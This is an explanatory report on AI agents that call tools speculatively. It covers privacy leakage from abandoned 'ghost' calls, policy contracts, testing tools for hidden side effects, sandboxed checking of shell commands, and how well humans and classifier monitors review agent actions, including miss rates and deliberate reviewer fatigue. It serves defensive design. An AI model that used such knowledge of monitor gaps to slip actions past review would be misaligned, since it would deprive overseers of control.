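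*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts work before the user has finished speaking. The software passes the user's words to the model a few at a time, and the model calls a tool as soon as it has enough information. The researchers sort the tools by hand into those that only read, which run immediately, and those that change something, which wait for the "commit point", when the user has finished and the model has stopped revising its plan. If later words make a read unnecessary, the software cancels the call or normally discards its result.

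The team compared this with an agent that waits for the whole request. The question-answering test required several searches, and the assistant test involved tasks such as sending messages on a simulated laptop:

| Model and test | Time, waiting | Time, reading ahead | Accuracy, waiting | Accuracy, reading ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's real-time model, questions | 4.5 s | 3.6 s | 71.6% | 71.0% |
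| OpenAI's real-time model, assistant | 7.6 s | 4.4 s | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, questions | 2.7 s | 1.2 s | 68.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, assistant | 4.1 s | 2.5 s | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, questions | 2.3 s | 1.1 s | 70.4% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, assistant | 5.0 s | 2.5 s | 66.8% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, natural speech | 9.3 s | 14.3 s | 22.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, natural speech | 5.6 s | 9.3 s | 19.2% | 15.3% |

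In the first six rows, the agent was 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast and slightly less accurate. That speedup is large for a voice assistant, and a good reason not to forbid speculation altogether. Part of it came from letting the model think while the user was still talking, which discloses nothing to a search company. Hooper and colleagues don't report how much came from sending reads early.

The last two rows come from 177 recorded requests by real people, who hesitated, repeated themselves and changed their minds. The new method was slower and less accurate on these requests because the models got stuck repeating actions. The times are rough, since each is an average of only 10 samples. An agent is also most likely to send a read it shouldn't have when people speak naturally. If an employee says, "Check whether the printing firm is being sued, no, sorry, the paper supplier", the agent may already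 have searched for the printing firm.

Hooper and colleagues hold back writes, an idea they borrowed from computer processors, which run ahead in a program and store any changes until it is clear the changes are needed. Mohammadi and colleagues cite the same hardware as a warning. Spectre, an attack disclosed in 2018, exploited the traces that a processor's abandoned reads leave behind, which another program can detect.

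### Counting what an observer learns

Mohammadi and colleagues use "ghost tool call" for a speculative call that the agent abandons after an outside party has seen it. To measure what these calls reveal, they compare the issued trace, *S*, which lists every call the runtime sent, with the committed trace, *C*, which lists only the calls in *S* that the runtime used.

Different observers see different parts of these lists. A search provider sees the query and the time, while someone watching the network sees the destination and the amount of data. The researchers write *O*ᵢ(*S*) for the part of the issued trace that observer *i* can see, and *O*ᵢ(*C*) for what that observer would have seen if the runtime had never speculated. The difference is the marginal exposure:

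Δᵢ = *O*ᵢ(*S*) \ *O*ᵢ(*C*)

The backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". An early call that proves useful can also add to Δᵢ if the observer records times, because the call arrived sooner than it would have otherwise.

Their main example begins with a tenant who asks, "What's the penalty for breaking my lease early?" While the model is still planning its answer, the runtime sends three calls:

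| Call | Sent after | To whom | Query | Does the agent use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | 0.10 s | Search company | "tenant rights lease termination penalty" | Yes |
| *e*₂ | 0.15 s | Search company | "available apartments near me" | No |
| *e*₃ | 0.25 s | Loan-rate service | "current personal loan rates" | No |

So *S* = {*e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃} and *C* = {*e*₁}. Leaving timing aside, the marginal exposure for each company is:

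- Search company: {*e*₁, *e*₂} \ {*e*₁} = {*e*₂}
- Loan-rate service: {*e*₃} \ ∅ = {*e*₃}

The tenant asked about a penalty, and the answer mentions nothing else. But the search company has reason to think the tenant is looking for a new flat, and the loan-rate service has reason to think somebody needs money. The tenant might only want to know the rule, but neither company can tell that the requests came from the model's guesses.

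In this notation, the team's first proposition is that if an observer keeps its own records, the runtime cannot remove a ghost call from that observer's *O*ᵢ(*S*) after the agent commits to a plan. The second is that Δᵢ can be non-empty even if every call in *S* is read-only. This second proposition applies directly to Hooper and colleagues' method, which selects calls to send early based on whether a tool changes anything.

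### Five ways to handle an early call

Because the runtime can't take a request back, Mohammadi and colleagues put the decision before the call leaves. Their Speculative Tool Privacy Contracts are rules that a program between the model and the tools applies to each proposed call. The program can take one of five actions: allow, rewrite, shadow, defer or block. It goes through these checks in order and stops at the first that applies:

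1. It blocks the call if the contract doesn't permit the tool or the destination.
2. It defers a speculative call, holding it until the agent has chosen its plan, if the model thinks it unlikely that the agent will need the result.
3. It rewrites the call in more general words if any part of it is highly sensitive.
4. It shadows the call, answering from a trusted local source, if the contract requires this for outside destinations.
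5. It defers the call if the task has used up its allowance of sensitive requests.
6. Otherwise it allows the call.

If a label is missing, the program defers or blocks the call. In the lease example, it could rewrite *e*₂ so its query no longer mentions apartments, and answer *e*₃ from a local copy of loan rates.

The researchers' sample contract for web searches sets the threshold in step 2 at 0.7. Suppose the accounts department's agent is reading the supplier's email and estimates a 40% chance that it will need to search for the printing firm, so the program holds the search. If the email turns out to be a thank-you note, the search company never receives the firm's name. If it is an invoice, the program reconsiders the search once the agent has committed to it, and the employee waits a little longer.

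The sample contract also rewrites sensitive queries that the agent definitely needs. This hides more from the search company, but the user gets an answer to a vaguer question.

### How much the early calls gave away

To test these policies, the team had models guess the hidden topic of a task from what a provider would see. In the simplest experiment, each of 30 tasks had a fixed plan, so that only the speculative calls varied, and the guessing model, Claude Opus 4.7, chose from 30 topics. The team then let a model write the plans for 30 tasks. Finally, it took one set of model-written plans for 150 tasks and ran the same proposed calls through every policy. The table shows the share of correct guesses:

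| Policy | 30 tasks, fixed plans | 30 tasks, model's plans | 150 tasks, same calls replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speculation | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.080 |
| Unrestricted speculation | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.104 |
| Speculation with read-only tools only | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.124 |
| Rewriting | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.029 |
| Local substitutes | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Random guessing | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.007 |

Restricting speculation to read-only tools made no difference in the first two experiments, as expected from the second proposition. Cleaning up the record after the agent had committed to a plan also made no difference. That policy scored 0.97 with fixed plans, the same as unrestricted speculation.

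The size of the leak is much less certain than the ranking of the policies. Speculation more than doubled the share of correct guesses when the researchers fixed the plans. With 150 tasks, it raised the share only from 0.080 to 0.104, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.052). The fixed plans do isolate the effect of ghost calls, as the team argues, but the people who wrote those plans also chose the ghost calls. The smaller increase is probably a better guide to what a model does on its own, at least on tasks like these.

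In the last two experiments, rewriting and local substitutes scored well below no speculation. A policy can score that low only by hiding searches that the agent needed. In the prototype, for example, a local substitute's result stays in use after the agent commits to the plan, so the provider never receives the query. These policies therefore reduce ordinary query leakage as well as the extra leakage from speculation, and the table doesn't show the two reductions separately.

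A test with a real search service, DuckDuckGo, gave a similar gap, with scores of 0.49 for unrestricted speculation and 0.04 for rewriting. That test had no version without speculation, but a separate timing test on DuckDuckGo did. With a weaker guessing model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores were 0.30 without speculation, 0.39 with it and 0.10 with rewriting. On those figures, most of what the search company could infer came from searches the agent would have sent anyway.

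The policies also had to hide the query. When the team removed the topic from every web address in the 150-task test, the guessing model did no worse. A filter that deleted personal details such as names from free text didn't help either, because a query like "tenant rights lease termination penalty" contains none. An implementation of the labelling approach used by FIDES scored 0.131, about the same as unrestricted speculation.

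The company's own records revealed nearly as much as the provider's. A model that saw only the runtime's log, which contained shortened queries, guessed correctly 24% of the time, compared with 26% when it had everything the provider could see.

### What the extra calls bought

With fixed plans, unrestricted speculation sent 4.0 calls per task to outside providers instead of 1.0. When a model wrote the plans, it proposed about eight speculative calls per task and abandoned 82% to 89% of them.

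In return, the median time in the DuckDuckGo test fell 5.4%, from 8.39 seconds to 7.94, though the slowest 1% of runs took longer, 14.2 seconds instead of 11.6. When each task needed at least three tools at once, the median time fell 12.3%, from 5.00 seconds to 4.38. With rewriting, the saving was still 11.3%, so checking calls before sending them doesn't cancel the benefit of sending them early.

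Hooper and colleagues saved much more because their agent works while the user is talking. In the DuckDuckGo test, the model spent about 5.5 seconds proposing calls and the early searches took only 0.35 seconds, so starting them early could save little time. An agent with slow tools would gain more from reading ahead than one that spends most of its time running the model.

Speculation made no clear difference to answer quality. A model graded the final answers on 30 tasks, and all twelve policies scored between 0.77 and 0.83, with overlapping margins of error. The policy without speculation scored highest, at 0.833, and unrestricted speculation scored 0.783. But the tools were simulated, so the test doesn't show how much worse a local substitute would be than a real web search.

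### Labels that the policies depend on

The contracts come with a proof that speculation reveals no forbidden information to an observer, under three conditions. Every call must pass through the checking program before logs, caches, retry queues or anything else can record it. Rewritten or substituted calls must leave out the sensitive part, and the labels must be correct.

The prototype labelled query sensitivity poorly, giving every query the label "intent-revealing" without looking at its content. Compared with Claude Opus 4.7's labels on 394 calls, its sensitivity labels had a macro-F1 of 0.10, on a scale where 1 is perfect and each category counts equally. The good results for rewriting therefore come from a policy that treated all searches as sensitive, even harmless ones. A better labeller might let more useful queries through but also miss some revealing ones. In another test, the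 team deliberately marked up to 20% of the sensitive labels as public, and rewriting still leaked less than unrestricted speculation.

*Ghost Tool Calls* is a preprint, and a model generated most of its tasks from templates on subjects such as health, law and money. Many requests to agents are less private, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary use would reveal something that matters. The study also assumes that the company running the model can be trusted. If the model runs in the cloud, its provider sees even the calls that the checking program blocks.

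## How should a designer decide which reads may run freely?

A designer can have the runtime check a few facts about each call before sending it, then choose the least restrictive treatment that deals with the call's effects. A read-only label is too weak a basis for this decision, and holding back every read would make agents very slow.

### Why the same tool can need different treatment

Coding agents usually decide when to ask for permission by category of tool, according to *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a paper on when agents should act, ask or refuse. Neither a category nor a read-only label works well for a general fetch tool, because the risk varies from call to call. The accounts department's agent might use the tool to open the printing firm's public price list, and then an address the model has built from ledger entries. The first call carries little risk, but the second could leak details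 of the company's payments.

The risk of a call also depends on the rest of the session. According to the Model Context Protocol post, whether a tool for searching email is safe depends on which other tools the agent has.

The same command can have different effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which can delete the source code in one project and only temporary files in another.

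Five questions cover most of what matters about a nominally read-only call:

- Who receives the request? It may go to the company's own server, a supplier, a search company or an unknown site. Any outside service that logs the agent's calls counts as well.
- What do its arguments reveal? This includes the search words, the full address, and what the call gives away when somebody combines it with earlier ones.
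- Whose credentials does it carry? An employee's login ties the visit to her and lets the call do anything she could do.
- What may it change or cost?
- Is a repeat harmless? If not, the runtime should turn off automatic retries for that call.

The request contains the address, the search words and the login, so the runtime can check them without trusting the tool's supplier. Changes, costs and repeats depend on how the server behaves, so someone has to test for them.

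Mohammadi and colleagues argue against giving each call a single risk score, though it would be simpler, because different remedies depend on different facts. If a search is sensitive and the agent probably won't need it, the runtime should wait. If the agent certainly needs the search, waiting achieves nothing and the runtime should reword it instead. A single score could treat these two cases alike.

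### Four outcomes

The answers lead to one of four outcomes:

1. The runtime runs the call at once.
2. It runs the call in a quieter form, such as fetching an email with BODY.PEEK, opening a page without a login, or making a search more general.
3. It waits until the agent has settled on a plan that needs the call.
4. It asks the user.

The runtime should first look for a form of the read with fewer side effects, because that often delays no one. Waiting adds some delay, and asking the user comes last because it also takes up their attention. One call may need several of these steps. The contract actions that Mohammadi and colleagues propose also include blocking, which a company will still want for certain destinations, but they don't include asking the user.

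Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar distinction. In this mode, Claude Code can read and search local files without a check. A second model, called a classifier, decides whether web fetches and calls to outside tools may proceed, even though many of these calls only read.

### Does every log entry count?

Judged by these questions, almost every request to another machine has an effect, because the server usually logs it and the runtime can't delete the entry. If a permanent trace were enough to require approval, an agent would need permission to open a public web page. The delays would soon add up. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 43 developers using coding agents and found an average of 10.8 tool calls per user request.

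The rule therefore needs a test of consequence. Would the user object to the effect if they knew about it? Could somebody undo it? And does it grow with scale? An entry in the log of a public price list can't be undone, but hardly anyone would object to it. Permanence matters only when somebody would mind:

| Would the user object? | Can somebody undo it? | What the runtime does |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Runs the call, with a limit if the effect grows with scale |
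| Yes | Yes | Uses a quieter form if there is one, or keeps a record of what to undo |
| Yes | No | Uses a quieter form, waits or asks |

A designer can set limits on reads whose effects are trivial once but serious in bulk. One visit puts no real load on a website, but 10,000 might. A search about brochure colours reveals little, but five related searches together can reveal a legal dispute. The runtime could allow a fixed number of pages per site and a fixed number of sensitive searches per task, and ask for approval only when the agent reaches a limit.

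*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes a similar test, sorting actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. It warns that overly broad categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain. Consumers also seem to care about being able to undo an action. In a survey by Okta, which sells sign-in technology, only 37% of North American consumers were ready to let AI make final decisions or handle routine tasks for them. For most uses, though, more than half were willing if they could approve or undo the action, according to Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026). The survey asked about actions such as purchases, and people may feel differently about reads.

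The test has two weaknesses. First, the runtime has to guess what a user would object to, and users differ. A company can settle the common cases in advance, for example by deciding that suppliers may see when the department opens an invoice, except during a dispute. Second, a user may not care about harm to others, such as the firm that pays when an agent opens its advertisement. A designer concerned about such harm should ask whether anyone affected would object, not only the user.

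### Testing a tool for hidden effects

A designer can find many hidden effects by running a tool on test data. Four tests complement one another:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the system before and after the call | Messages marked as read, advanced counters, changed files | Changes in other systems, and changes that happen later |
| Send the same call twice | One-time links, hidden queue messages, a second charge | Effects that don't alter the answer or the bill, such as a second alert |
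| Record all outgoing traffic | Undeclared destinations, private data in requests | What the recipient does with the data or passes on |
| Use a test account and watch the other side | Alerts, read receipts, "viewed" marks | Private logs, and differences between test and real accounts |

The before-and-after comparison needs a control. Suppose a tester sets up a mailbox with 20 unread messages. She lists the unread messages, waits a minute and lists them again. Then she runs the mail tool and makes a third list. If the first two lists show 20 messages and the third shows 17, the tool has probably marked three as read. Without the second list, she couldn't tell whether another program was already changing the mailbox. She has to make the lists with a command that leaves the messages unread, or the listing itself will change the count.

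Wu and colleagues automated this comparison for shell commands, the typed instructions that programming agents use heavily. Their system, Caper, works in four steps:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's container, an isolated environment with its own files.
2. It runs the proposed command there with the network switched off, and records which files the command reads or changes and which connections it attempts.
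3. It gives a short report of these effects to another model, which decides whether they fit the user's request.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

In one test, an agent ran a script that was supposed to check a project's software packages. The script read a file of login credentials and tried to contact outside addresses, though nothing in the command's text indicated that it would. The model blocked the script because the report showed what it had done.

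Observing a command's effects worked better than predicting them, and the clear gain was in letting harmless commands run. The researchers built 102 tasks with a harmful tool, each with a twin in which the same tool was harmless. When the model predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With observed effects, it blocked 1.0%. Slightly more of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with observation (7.8%) than with prediction (3.9%). The researchers designed the tasks themselves and ran each system once per task.

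Caper switches off the network because a rollback can't undo a request that has already been sent. As a result, it can't show what outside services would do. If the agent tries to open the printing firm's invoice, Caper can report the attempt, but the request never reaches the billing site. Wu and colleagues suggest a recording proxy that answers with placeholders, which would let the program continue and show its later requests. But a tool may behave differently when it receives a placeholder, and a malicious one may detect the test or delay its harmful actions.

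A test account helps with this gap. The accounts department could sign up as a seller on the same billing service, send itself an invoice and let the agent open it while somebody watches the seller's screen to see whether the invoice changes to "viewed" and whether the seller gets an alert. Opening the link again would show whether it still works and whether it sends another alert. Some effects come later, like a follow-up email three days after the visit, so the tester should keep the account open for a while.

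When a tool runs on someone else's server, traffic recording can capture the department's request to that server but not what the server then sends elsewhere. No outside test can show what a third party does inside its own systems, such as how long a search company keeps a query, so the designer has to rely on a contract or assume the worst.

Even if 30 test calls show no side effects, the true rate could still be as high as about one call in ten. The result also applies only to the tool version tested, so a new version or server address requires another test.

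### Verdicts on the invoice task

Suppose the printing firm's email gives the invoice number, so the agent can check the ledger before it opens the link. The questions then give these verdicts:

| Read | Who receives it, and what may happen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The mail provider. The message may appear as read to colleagues | Run in a quieter form |
| Ledger | The company's own database server, which logs the query | Run at once |
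| Invoice link | The printing firm, which may see the visit. The link may work only once | Wait until the ledger shows that the invoice is unpaid |
| Web search | A search company, which learns the supplier's name | Check the company's own supplier records first |

The mail provider already holds the messages, so it learns little from the search words. The agent uses the department's login, but if it fetches only the text and doesn't change the read flag, colleagues' unread mail stays marked unread and no tracking pixels load. With those settings, repeating the call does no harm, and nobody has to approve it.

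The ledger query stays inside the company and runs under an account that can only read payments. If the database charges by the amount of data scanned, the runtime should also cap the query's cost. Repeating the query is harmless, and the agent should do so just before any payment.

The invoice link is personal, so opening it shows the printing firm who has visited. Unless the email includes the invoice as an attachment, there may be no way to read it without the firm knowing. But an employee who asks an agent to settle an invoice is unlikely to object to the supplier seeing that somebody opened it. The call should therefore wait for the ledger, then run without asking the employee. The runtime shouldn't retry it automatically, because a repeat may be harmful.

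However, the agent should ask before opening the link if the department is disputing the bill, because the firm may draw conclusions from the visit. It should do the same if the department has never dealt with the linked site, because the email may be a fraud. A runtime with OpenAI's check on addresses might ask in ordinary cases too.

The web search uses no employee's login and changes nothing, and repeating it reveals little more to the search provider. For a supplier that the company already pays, the company's own records are a better place to check bank details. For a new supplier, the agent can search for the name alone. In a dispute, it should search in general terms or ask before searching for the details.

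With these verdicts, the agent reads the email, checks the ledger, sees last week's payment and stops. It doesn't visit the printing firm's site or send the search company a query, and the employee doesn't have to approve anything. When the invoice is unpaid, the agent takes slightly longer, because it can't open the link and query the ledger at the same time.

### How well do people review requests?

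The verdicts use confirmations sparingly because people review them badly when there are many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. The company's experiment with paid testers is better evidence. Only 13.6% of them refused a clearly dangerous command, and refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

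The study is limited because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the classifier missed 17%, and Anthropic said the classifier was not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes changes. The study also tested dangerous commands, so it doesn't show whether a person or a classifier would notice that opening a page will alert a supplier.

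The wording of a prompt probably matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions had been approved automatically, sometimes because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files. Similarly, "Open this address?" doesn't explain the effect of a read. "Open the printer's final offer? The firm may see that you have read it" does, so the employee can decide whether to allow it.

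Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users may reject a plan because they want a different approach, but people seem to pay more attention to plans. An agent could therefore use its plan to list the reads that need approval and ask about them together.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that reviewers' attention is limited. A reviewer who gets 500 requests a day is likely to start approving them automatically, even though most people call such a system safer than one that sends five. The paper's results come from modelling, not from studies of reviewers. An attacker could also tire reviewers out deliberately, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks.

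### The delay

An automated check is fast. Caper's model took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, and the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command.

A person takes longer, though the evidence is patchy. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people spent 23.9 and 13.8 seconds intervening in two settings, not counting the time a request waits while the person is doing something else. In the TraceLab data, the median gap before a developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, and a tenth of the gaps lasted more than 20 minutes. Those gaps include reading and thinking, so they are only a rough guide to how long a confirmation might wait.

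People also lose time to an interruption after they have answered it. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 daily agent users. Eleven said they switched to other work while the agent ran, and some stayed away longer than they had intended. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture and security work. Approving an invoice link is much simpler than these tasks, but the request may interrupt an employee who is doing something difficult.

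A sandbox removes many of these requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. But a sandbox works mainly for local commands. If it lets the agent open the printing firm's invoice, the firm can still see the visit.

### Counting the confirmations

Many applications ask for no confirmation at all. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, found that 62.8% of 1,714 applications ran an enabled tool without asking the user first. The table compares this policy with asking about every read and with asking by the questions above. The numbers are illustrative. They assume that the department handles 200 invoices a month, that each originally led to four reads, and that a confirmation takes 20 seconds:

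| Policy | Confirmations for the invoice task | Confirmations in a month | Time spent confirming in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for none | 0 | 0 | None |
| Ask for all | 4 | 800 | About 4.4 hours |
| Ask by the questions | 0 | 20 | About 7 minutes |

The 20 confirmations come from the invoice links. Suppose the ledger shows that 20 of the 200 invoices are already paid, so the agent never opens those links. Of the other 180, 160 lead to billing sites that the department has used before, 12 lead to unfamiliar sites, and 8 belong to disputed bills. The agent asks about the last two groups:

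12 + 8 = 20

If the agent never asked for confirmation, it would open all 20 links without anybody knowing. If it always asked, those 20 requests would be mixed in with 780 harmless ones, at about 40 requests per working day. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands after a similar number of prompts. Using the questions to decide when to ask produces about one request a day, which gives the employee a better chance of noticing a fraudulent link. But the testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so the department shouldn't rely on confirmation alone.

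The number of approval requests depends heavily on how often the company deals with new suppliers. If half of the 180 links led to unfamiliar sites, the agent might have to ask up to 98 times. The department could reduce this by letting one approval cover all later invoices from the same site. But the agent could then open a fraudulent link on an approved site without asking, for example after the domain has changed hands.
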